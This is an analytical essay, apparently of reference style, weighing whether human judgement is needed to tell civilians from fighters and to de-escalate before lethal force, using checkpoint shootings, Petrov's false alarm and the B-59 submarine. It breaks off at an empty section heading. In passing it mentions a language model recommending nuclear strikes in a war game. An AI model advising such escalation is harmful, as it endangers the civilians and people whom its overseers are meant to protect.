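# Human judgement in de-escalation and civilian identification: the argument against letting machines choose lethal targets

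## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons since the early 1980s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments now disagree about whether machines may choose people as targets. One argument against allowing this is that killing in war involves two tasks that need a human being: telling civilians from fighters, and calming a confrontation before it grows. The main reply is that future machines could do both more reliably than frightened, tired or angry soldiers.

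Both tasks arose on 14 June 2005 at a US Marine checkpoint in Ramadi, west of Baghdad. At 3:30 p.m. a maroon Opel sped towards the marines, and its driver ignored their hand and arm signals. At about 100 metres they fired at the front grille. The car kept coming at 40 to 45 miles an hour, so the marines fired at the driver, and it stopped directly in front of the orange cones. Seven of the eleven civilians inside died, including two children. The family had put its children on the floor of the car, and the shots at the grille had probably travelled low through the vehicle. *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reproduces the US military log entry containing these details.

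The marines had reason to fear a speeding car. When soldiers killed two Iraqi civilians in a vehicle near Tal Afar that January, the official account, DVIDS's *Iraqis Killed Attempting to Drive Through Military Patrol* (2005), cited at least five car bombs since the start of the month. In September a suicide car bomb near an Iraqi checkpoint in the same town killed seven people, according to Iraq Body Count's *Seven by suicide car bomb in Tal Afar*.

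US troops also had a drill for such moments, which the army called "escalation of force". It began with horns, lights and flares, went on to warning shots, then to shots at the tyres and engine, and allowed fire at the driver only as a last resort. Each step threatens the driver but also gives him another chance to stop, if he understands it. In September 2008, an elderly man with cataracts was driving a pickup in Ninewah province and apparently could not see the soldiers who waved and showed their weapons. When he realised that they were shooting, he tried to stop, but his brakes were bad and the soldiers killed him. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used the same logs to count 681 civilians and 120 insurgents killed in such incidents between 2004 and 2009.

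People made every one of these decisions, so either side can cite the scene as evidence. It shows how much someone has to understand about a stranger in a few seconds, and that the people deciding failed to understand it.

### The argument in steps

1. Whoever chooses targets for lethal force has to perform certain tasks.
2. Two of those tasks are telling civilians from fighters and lowering the level of violence where that is possible.
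3. Both tasks need human judgement.
4. So nobody should delegate the choice of lethal targets to a machine.

Step 2 is better supported for identification than for de-escalation. The law of war plainly requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, but it is much less clear that it requires them to calm an encounter with enemy soldiers. In a 2019 paper, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, noted that lawyers still dispute whether an attacker may strike a member of the enemy's forces at any time, so long as that person is still in the fight. The paper also helps the argument by noting that people who decide on an attack can decide against it, even when the person in view fits the description of a valid target. De-escalation mostly consists of using that freedom to hold back.

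Step 4 follows only where the two tasks come up. When a ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea, there are no civilians to identify and nobody to talk down. Some firm opponents of delegation accept this. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground, against enemies who hide among civilians. Taken strictly, the argument is about weapons that target people or operate where people are.

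### Three meanings of "need"

Most of the dispute is over step 3, where the word "need" is ambiguous. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body with a mandate to uphold the law of war, separates objections that rest on the limits of technology from objections that would stand whatever the technology could do. A technological limit may be temporary or permanent, so step 3 can be read as three different claims.

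The *present-limits claim* is that machines cannot yet do these tasks well enough. A machine that identified civilians and defused encounters to an acceptable standard, in conditions close to those of combat, would refute it. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller take the human soldier as the standard, and they complain that writers on both sides accept this in theory but hardly anyone carries out the comparison.

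The *permanent-limits claim* is that machines will never do these tasks well enough. Ramos makes this claim about close combat, where he thinks AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do" and that more data or computing power will not help. His evidence includes his own worst day, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He grants that software that flagged contradictions between those reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. A broader version of the claim is that the fault lies in the technical character of the weapons, not in the poor choices of the commanders who use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*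 (2025) sets out this version in order to dispute it.

The claim that machines will never be able to make these judgements is harder to refute than the claim that they cannot make them yet. A good result on a test range would not refute it, because its holder can answthat a street is not a test range. Stronger evidence would be success in the cases the holder calls impossible, such as Ramos's example of a child crouched by a road who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Failures by today's systems support the present-limits claim but leave the permanent one open. Trabucco and Heller treat both as empirical questions and remark that even leading roboticists will not confidently predict where the technology will go. That seems right for forecasts. But some people who say "never" mean that a machine with a flawless record would only be matching human verdicts, and would not be judging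 at all. They have moved, perhaps without noticing, to a different claim, which no record could refute.

The *claim in principle* is that a human should decide even if machines do the tasks better. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, frames this as a question of which decisions call for people "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't". Article 36 draws the same distinction with two headings, "Targeting the wrong people" and "Targeting people wrongly". The first is about the fear of error, while the second is about objections to how and why someone becomes a target, whatever the result. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) even suggests that weapons that strictly comply with the law could still be incompatible with its underlying humanitarian ethos.

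Test results cannot refute the claim that it is wrong in principle for a machine to select a human being for death. Only a moral argument can, and Trabucco and Heller offer one. They argue that if machines complied with the law better than soldiers, a ban would amount to preferring more death to less simply because humans were doing the killing. Anyone who relies on this claim also gains little by citing de-escalation and civilian identification, because the claim applies equally when the target is an enemy soldier who is easy to identify and miles from the nearest civilian.

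People can hold more than one of these claims, as the ICRC does. But they cannot fairly use evidence for the present claim to defend the permanent one, or switch to the claim in principle whenever a machine does well and switch back when it does badly.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and advisory software

The definition in the opening sentence is close to the one in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which also explains how such weapons work. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape or some other signal, and software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon fires. The person who activated it does not choose the particular object or person that triggers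 it, and probably does not know where or when it will strike.

A remotely piloted drone works differently from an autonomous weapon, however far away its pilot is. In the ICRC's comparison, a human using a remote-controlled weapon chooses to attack a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner now, whereas a human using an autonomous weapon accepts an attack on any armoured vehicle that fits the signature, somewhere within a given number of square kilometres, at some point in the next minutes or hours. A drone that flies itself to the area, or locks on to a target its pilot has already chosen, is still not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

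A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person still decides whether to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Such systems are already in use. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, cites reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the war with Iran through a military platform called the Maven Smart System. Only the person's decision distinguishes such a system from an autonomous weapon, so the distinction means little if the person gives that decision little attention.

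The definition covers more weapons than most people expect. It does not mention AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it. More sophisticated examples include the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. When too many missiles come in at once, its operator can let an algorithm target and hit them. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on these weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (Schneider) that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous systems since the early 1980s. Yet he classes a radar-guided missile as only semi-autonomous, because the pilot believed there was a particular target before launching it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and the radar it homes in on might stand on the roof of a school. The distinction is a fine one,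 and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means.

According to the ICRC, militaries now generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. The argument about civilians and de-escalation therefore largely concerns weapons that states might field next.

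The human role is usually called the "loop" for short, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines three grades of it. A hypothetical example is a computer-controlled gun at the Ramadi checkpoint.

- **In the loop:** the system picks out the Opel and waits. It fires only if a marine authorises it.
- **On the loop:** the system fires without authorisation, but a marine watches and can override it.
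- **Out of the loop:** the system fires with no authorisation, no supervision and no chance to intervene.

The gun is an autonomous weapon in both of the last two settings under the US definition, which the Mitchell Institute (2024) quotes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09. An override switch does not change its category. A single weapon can also move between the grades. Heller (2023) could not establish whether Russia's Lancet drones or Ukraine's Punishers had ever operated fully autonomously, because a human normally supervises their missions.

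The loop terms leave out everything that happens before the weapon is switched on. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes has exercised considerable judgement, even with nobody on the loop afterwards, whereas a marine with two seconds to press "approve" may exercise very little. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, therefore urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement.

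### Whom the law protects

The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards the substance of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

- **Distinction (Article 48).** Parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
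- **Doubt (Article 50).** If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must presume that he or she is one.
- **Direct participation in hostilities (Article 51).** Civilians have protection from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and they lose it only for as long as that lasts.
- **Hors de combat (Article 41).** Nobody may attack a person who is out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

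The only people an attacker may lawfully target are thus members of a state's armed forces, members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function, and civilians while they directly participate in hostilities. Misidentification means attacking a person or object in the mistaken belief that it is a lawful target.

Appearance alone often does not show which rule applies. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he means to help the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does it. A camera might record the same movements in both cases. A person's status can also change within seconds, as when a soldier who was firing is hit and falls unconscious.

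In Ramadi, a man driving a bomb at the marines would have been a lawful target while he was doing so, but a father who missed a hand signal would not. Article 50 presumes at first that every driver is a civilian, but it does not forbid all fire under uncertainty. According to the ICRC, the attacker has to assess whether the circumstances provide enough indicators to warrant an attack. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "enough", and the case for a human decision rests largely on that gap.

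### Escalation at three levels

Escalation is a rise in the level of violence or in the risk of further violence. De-escalation is any act that lowers either, from holding fire to making a concession. Both terms cover events of very different sizes.

The *street encounter* is the smallest scale, involving a handful of people and lasting a few seconds. A soldier can lower the danger by waving, waiting a moment longer, or placing the warning signs further up the road to allow more time. This mostly takes skill at reading strangers, such as judging whether a driver has seen the soldier.

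In a *clash between forces*, such as an exchange of fire between two patrols on a disputed border, commanders have minutes or days to decide what to do. They can order their troops to hold fire or pull back, or they can call the other side. The typical danger is inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that neither side intended. This can happen when one patrol fires a warning shot and the other mistakes it for the start of an attack.

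In a *nuclear crisis* the parties are governments, and a mistake could kill millions. Paul Scharre opens *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with an example from September 1983. On 1 September the Soviet military shot down a commercial airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul, killing 269 people. The Soviet Union went on alert for fear of retaliation. It was still on alert on the night of 26 September, when it received a false alarm of an American attack and de-escalation meant disbelieving that warning.

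The machine's role differs at each level. At a checkpoint it could be the weapon itself. In a nuclear crisis it is more likely to be software that warns or advises a leader or officer who still decides, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. We can therefore learn little about how a language model would advise a president from a gun that reliably held its fire at a roadblock, or about the gun from a model that recommended nuclear strikes in a war game.

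## The case that telling civilians from fighters takes a human

Under the law of war, whether an attacker may shoot someone often depends on what that person is doing and for what purpose. A weapon's sensors record how people look and move. People who think identification needs a human argue that a machine cannot reliably work out someone's legal status from appearance and movement, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

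Sharkey (2012), a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made an early version of the argument in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. He argued that robots lacked three things they would need to comply with the rule of distinction. First, they lacked adequate sensing. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might establish that something was human, but little else. Some laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Second, robots lacked a usable definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in enough detail, but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Third, even if sensors could pick out every uniform, a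 robot would still lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that people bring to hard cases.

Article 36, in *Targeting people* (2019), calls the contours, features and gestures that sensors capture "proxy indicators", because they stand in for the human being. A proxy is only as reliable as its link to what it represents. Carrying a rifle may be a fair sign of a fighter on a front line empty of civilians, but it is a poor one in a town where shopkeepers keep rifles.

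*Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) noted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire) describes two more recent attacks that may have involved such weapons. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, had used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The evidence that these drones acted autonomously is thin, since it rests on the developer's claim in the first case and the apparent lack of an antenna in the second. It also does not show whether either system could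 distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

### Direct participation, one criterion at a time

When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to identify many of them by their conduct. The legal question is then whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets three criteria, and an act has to meet all of them before the civilian loses protection.

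The *threshold of harm* requires that the act be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack. Sensors do best on this criterion because a lot of harm is visible. A camera can capture a muzzle flash, the outline of a rocket launcher or a man digging a hole in a road. It is much less useful when the harmful act looks ordinary. A man on a phone may be telling gunners where a patrol is, or he may be talking to his family. Intercepting the call could show which he is doing, but the weapon would need access to the intercept.

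*Direct causation* requires a direct link between the act and the harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains this as harm caused "in one step", not in some unspecified future operation. Someone who buries a bomb on a patrol's route meets the criterion, but someone who sells fertiliser that another person later makes into a bomb does not. A camera might film both carrying the same sack, because the difference lies in a plan that involves other people, perhaps in another town and on another day. Long surveillance might reveal it by following the sack from the shop to the roadside, but a weapon that has just arrived has only a few seconds of footage.

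*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another. It separates a thief who steals weapons to sell from one who steals them for the enemy. No sensor measures purpose, so software would have to infer it, for example from where the thief drives afterwards.

But soldiers have to infer purpose too, since nobody perceives it directly. So the argument has to be that humans draw better conclusions than machines from the same evidence, or that they know how to get more, not that only humans have the evidence.

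Sometimes the available evidence is not enough for anyone to tell a civilian from a fighter. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed, a former military police soldier, recalls re-entering Ukraine as a civilian with a drone he meant to fly, in a vehicle normally used for humanitarian work. Footage of a strike on that vehicle would have looked like an attack on an aid mission. Whether he was directly participating in hostilities at that moment depended on facts that "no brief video could supply".

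Governments also disagree about the test itself. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the US Defense Department's approach in its Law of War Manual with the ICRC's. A programmer would therefore have to choose a legal standard before trying to code it. An army training human soldiers also has to choose one, but it can leave more of the detail to them.

### Surrender and wounds

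Surrender should be easier for a machine to recognise, because someone who is surrendering wants the other side to notice. Raised hands, a white flag and a dropped rifle are conventional signs that software can learn. In 2010, South Korea began testing the SGR-1, a sentry robot that detects people with heat and motion sensors, along its border with the North. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of an earlier test that involved a surrendering soldier.

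When someone surrenders, the SGR-1 sends a warning to a command centre, where soldiers can talk to the person before they decide whether to fire. A man may raise his hands out of fear, as a trick, or while his friend beside him is still reaching for a gun. Soldiers can tell him to lie down and watch what he does. An explosive drone diving at him leaves no time for this, however well its camera recognises raised hands. The SGR-1 reportedly also has an automatic mode, in which it can fire without a human decision.

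Wounds are harder to judge, because a badly wounded man may be unable to signal anything. Human Rights Watch imagines a sentry robot that has shot an intruder once. The blast may only have knocked him over, or he may be faking an injury. He may have a slight wound that would let soldiers detain him if they moved quickly, or he may be too badly hurt to threaten anyone, in which case a second shot would be unlawful. An infrared camera would show a warm body on the ground in every case. Better sensors might detect bleeding or shallow breathing, but they would not reveal whether he meant to reach for his weapon.

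Equipment can also be misleading during medical evacuations. At a drone school near Kyiv, Reed and some students discussed attacks on these evacuations. Medics wear uniforms and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, which does not by itself end their legal protection. An infantryman who helps carry a stretcher gains no medical protection, but the wounded man on it is still protected. A medic and an infantryman carrying the same stretcher can therefore have different legal status, even if they wear the same uniform and have similar rifles.

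Reed's anecdote also reflects poorly on human operators. Several of the students treated uncertainty as permission to attack, and he wonders how many people still care enough to ask who is in the picture. A person can have all the understanding this argument attributes to people and still choose not to use it.

Part of the ICRC's concern is that circumstances can change while an autonomous weapon is operating. Laurent Gisel, who heads its division for arms and the conduct of hostilities, noted that a combatant can surrender or be wounded, civilians can enter the area, and the weapon may meet a situation that nobody anticipated. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes these remarks, from August 2026. Even if the person who switched the weapon on judged the area correctly, that judgement may be out of date when the weapon fires, unless the weapon can make the same judgement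 again just before firing.

### A figure crouching by a road

Take Ramos's example of the child crouched by a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb, and suppose that a patrol is 200 metres away. A single image would give a classifier the figure's size and posture, perhaps an object in its hands, and perhaps some disturbed earth. An experienced soldier would draw on much more:

- what normally happens at that spot at that hour, such as children walking home or farmers clearing a ditch
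- whether anyone has planted bombs on that stretch before, and whether the enemy could have predicted the patrol's route
- what everyone else is doing, since traffic that flows past as usual is reassuring and a suddenly empty street is not
- how the figure reacts on noticing the patrol: by waving, freezing, running away or carrying on
- whether an adult nearby seems to be minding the child, or watching the patrol
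- what the soldier could learn by stopping, shouting, sending an interpreter or simply waiting ten minutes

A machine could have access to nearly all of this. Software with a year of footage might have a better record of the street's routine than a soldier who arrived last week, and a robot with a loudspeaker could shout. But nobody could list beforehand every fact that might matter. On another street, the decisive one might be a funeral, a broken water pipe or a local game that involves burying things.

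Human Rights Watch uses an example to suggest how people tell civilians from fighters. A frightened mother runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can identify with her fear and recognise the game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. The example draws on a claim by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello that a system without emotions cannot use its own states to predict how people will feel or act.

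That may be true, but it describes only one way of predicting people. Software might learn from recordings how frightened parents run, without feeling fear. The law does not require empathy either, since the belligerent nexus criterion concerns what an act is designed to do, and feelings are only one clue to that. People who are capable of empathy can also fail to use it. The marines at Ramadi had all the emotions this explanation requires, and they still misread the car.

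### Can anyone write the rule down?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who was a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory for twenty years, presented the argument at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) reasons roughly as follows.

1. Rules for soldiers, including the rule of distinction, never fully specify how they apply to a particular situation. Whoever gives the order counts on the soldier to work that out.
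2. Soldiers do so through "situational awareness", which in the military definition she cites includes political, cultural, economic and demographic factors.
3. A machine can act on a rule only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for acting.
4. Nobody can specify those conditions for combat in advance, partly because opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.
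5. So a machine cannot apply the rule of distinction.

The first step is deliberately vague. Suchman thinks this vagueness makes a general rule usable by competent people, so a more precise treaty would not solve the problem.

Step 3 looks weakest. Programmers no longer have to define everything that software recognises. Nobody can define a cat in code, but software can learn to recognise cats from many labelled pictures. Sharkey's comparison with a knitting pattern has the same weakness. Suchman anticipated the objection and replied that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats rather than open-ended input. Her reply was stronger in 2016 than it is now, when a single model can take in text, images and sound.

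Labelling the training data is a more lasting problem. To train software on images of crouching figures, somebody has to know which of them were planting bombs. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a cat, but after a strike on a road nobody may ever find out what the dead were doing, and the army that fired may have recorded them as fighters. Software trained on such records would learn to repeat the army's mistakes, and a test against the same records would mark those mistakes as correct.

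Suchman also doubts that recognising a particular face or way of walking would help much, because it requires either a database of known people or a profile of suspicious ones, and profiles produce false positives. She mentions "signature strikes", in which data analysis picked out targets whose behaviour matched a supposed terrorist pattern, and says the unreliability of stereotyping discredited the practice. Humans approved those strikes, so the example shows a weakness of stereotyping in general rather than of machines in particular.

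Sharkey's criticism of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin involves the same gap between recognising a situation and following a rule. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful shots. Sharkey points out that the governor would depend entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built, and could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. A rule against shooting civilians is easy to program if another component identifies the civilians, but the dispute is about that component.

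### Ramos's mistake

Ramos builds his case for human judgement around a human error, his order to fire in Khowst. He writes that he got it wrong despite having air support, good communications, elite troops and decades of doctrine behind him.

A July article in Small Wars Journal (2026) objects that we should judge a technology by how it performs under defined conditions, whether or not it imitates what a person does. It adds, "A finger on a trigger is not automatically wiser." Heller similarly complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a human soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. That complaint does not apply to Ramos, who has described the opposite kind of soldier.

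He argues that a person should make the decision, with machines informing it. He thinks software could not have replaced him because soldiers "infer intent, consider context, assess behavior, and weigh social cues", while software compares pixels with statistical patterns. He says that those who treat this gap as temporary, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, are wrong.

The incident does not show that human judgement is more accurate. Every input pointed towards firing, and his judgement followed them. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too, so the incident is not good evidence for machines either. He grants that software might have caught a contradiction he missed, in which case it might do better at the task he failed that day. The incident is also weak evidence about identifying civilians, since the people hurt were Rangers. Ramos's stronger evidence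 is the crouching child, but that is one example of a hard case and does not show how often soldiers get it right.

The story does give a reason to want a person who answers for each decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done. That reason would apply just as much if the person made more mistakes than the machine.

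### Not yet, never, or not a machine's job

Sharkey makes a present-limits claim about distinction, though his forecast is pessimistic enough to sound like a permanent-limits claim. He "suspects" that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, but says in a footnote that as a scientist he cannot exclude some unforeseen development that would change his mind. He also allowed that machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years.

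Suchman does claim that the limit is permanent. She insists that her argument rests on empirical evidence and not on principle, and she calls the problem unsolved at best and, in her own view, unsolvable. Her evidence that nobody had made progress by 2016 supports "unsolved", but "unsolvable" depends on the claim that designers must specify every condition in advance. Without that claim, her argument only describes the limits of machines ten years ago, and someone needs to check whether they still hold. She would make the weapons' supporters responsible for that check. Drawing on the computer scientist David Parnas, she adds that simulated tests can show whether software meets its specification but not whether the specification fits the battle.

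Human Rights Watch also treats the limit on machines as permanent, since it says that technological fixes could not give a machine the ability to relate to people. It also argues from principle, citing the Martens Clause, which protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule does. Ramos uses the word "structurally", which also means the limit is permanent, but only for close combat on the ground.

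The ICRC's objection is partly practical and partly moral. Gisel's worry about unpredictable weapons could fade if engineers made them predictable. But in August 2026 the organisation's president joined the UN Secretary-General in describing the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line", as Savage Minds reported, and better sensors would not resolve that objection. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow connects the moral objection to distinction. He thinks the rule rests on respect for the humanity of our enemies, which an autonomous weapon fails to show, although he concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing.

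Some opponents of these weapons would rather not rely on distinction at all. A personal essay on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which Suchman belongs, points out that smoke, shadows and incoming fire limit people too. It adds that the duty to distinguish may fall on the states and commanders who use a weapon, not on the weapon. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* proposes declaring a new principle, that machines shall not decide to kill, without claiming to derive it from existing law.

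## The case that de-escalation takes a human

People who think humans are needed for de-escalation point to moments when someone had good grounds to respond violently, or orders that seemed to call for it, and found a reason not to. They credit people with five abilities, some of which machines lack more clearly than others.

### What a person might add

A person can doubt an alarm that looks valid by asking whether the reported attack makes sense, for instance whether any government would start a nuclear war that way. Software can compare two sensors and report low confidence when they disagree, but its confidence depends on its designers' assumptions, and if those are wrong it may report a false alarm as near certain. It would be hard to train software to assess whether an attack makes sense. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that machine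 learning generally needs very large data sets, which may not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack.

Waiting is the easiest of the five for a machine, since it only takes a timer. A robot also has no life to lose, which is one reason some people expect uncrewed systems to calm crises. Knowing when a delay is worth the risk is harder. At the Ramadi checkpoint, another second might have saved the family or let a bomber reach the marines, and whoever set the timer would have had to choose the length of the delay without knowing which.

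Reading the other side's intention is harder. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird warns that if an enemy eases off to make room for diplomacy, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. Laird admits that such signals are "vexing enough" when humans make all the decisions.

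The fourth ability is sending a signal that the other side understands. People facing soldiers who lower their rifles can see that the soldiers are taking a risk, but if a robot lowers its gun, they may not know whether they are seeing restraint, a software fault or an empty magazine. This difference is partly convention, though. Drivers understand a red light even though no person is operating it, and two armies could in principle agree on signals for their machines.

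Finally, a person can refuse an order or interpret it sensibly. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of troops told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Soldiers can work out what that means in a situation nobody foresaw, and can disregard guidance that no longer applies. An autonomous system would follow its programming. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That now looks wrong, since language models routinely interpret such instructions, although how they behave in simulated crises is a separate question. An army that built a weapon able to refuse bad orders would have to accept that it might also refuse good ones, including an order to hold fire, which is a risk armies already run with soldiers.

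### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that a siren howled and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability rated "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

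A separate group of operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to go by the computer. He was suspicious because the alert was so clear. It had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

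At other times Petrov gave other reasons. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes his thought that there were "people just like me" across the ocean, who probably did not want war. He also apparently reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could easily turn this second reason into a rule, but only after somebody had thought of it.

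According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the cause was sunlight. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible towards the sensor, perhaps for the first time since the system became operational the year before. Engineers use the term distribution shift for this kind of problem, in which a system meets conditions that differ from those in which its makers trained or tested it. RFE/RL reported that a program that should have filtered out the reflections failed.

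Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, despite the popular account. In an interview used in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he said that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. In PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a retired Russian general says that the satellite system was still on trial and outside the control loop. According to the article, a duty officer also had no say over launching missiles. Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil before firing anything, because they had built their forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

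The PIR Center's article is polemical, but it points out that Petrov's interviews differ on whether he could use what the other operators told him. If he used their reports, his doubt came partly from a second set of instruments, and software could have made the same comparison. Otherwise, it came from his own reasoning. Either way, giving his superiors correct advice under great pressure was a considerable achievement, though a smaller one than saving the world.

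### Three versions of what happened on B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The Americans' procedure for telling submarines to surface was to drop four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders say they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington. The signal sounded like an attack to the crew of B-59. The temperature on board was 45 to 50 degrees, carbon dioxide had built up and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the general staff.

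Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, says the danger arose while the submarine was under water. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that after an especially strong explosion Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

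Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, says Savitsky gave the order after the boat had surfaced. In Ketov's account, given by the National Security Archive (2022), American planes came in low with searchlights and cannon fire. Savitsky was convinced that he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but the signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

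The third version is Arkhipov's own, from a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He claims no part in calming anyone and does not say that the boat had a nuclear torpedo. He says everything depended on whether the cannon fire counted as an armed attack. Just before it began, a searchlight dazzled the captain so badly that he could not give orders. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov adds that if Savitsky had dived at the first shots, nobody on board would have stopped to ask where the plane was aiming. Arkhipov had a motive to play the incident down, since he thought press reports about it defamed the navy.

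In many retellings, Arkhipov vetoes the launch. According to the National Interest's *Exposed*, he was entitled to a say, but Orlov describes a consultation and Ketov describes one man calming another. Neither mentions a vote, and neither witnessed the exchange on the tower.

If Ketov is right, Arkhipov understood a signal that his captain had misread. This is good evidence for having a second person present, but weaker evidence for people in general, because the danger also came from a person. A machine would not have been hot and exhausted, but it would have needed a rule for deciding whether shells passing close to the boat were an attack or a warning, and whoever wrote the rule would have had to foresee the question. Luck also played a part, since either a blocked stairway or a searchlight gave the officers the moment they needed.

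### A crowd in Najaf

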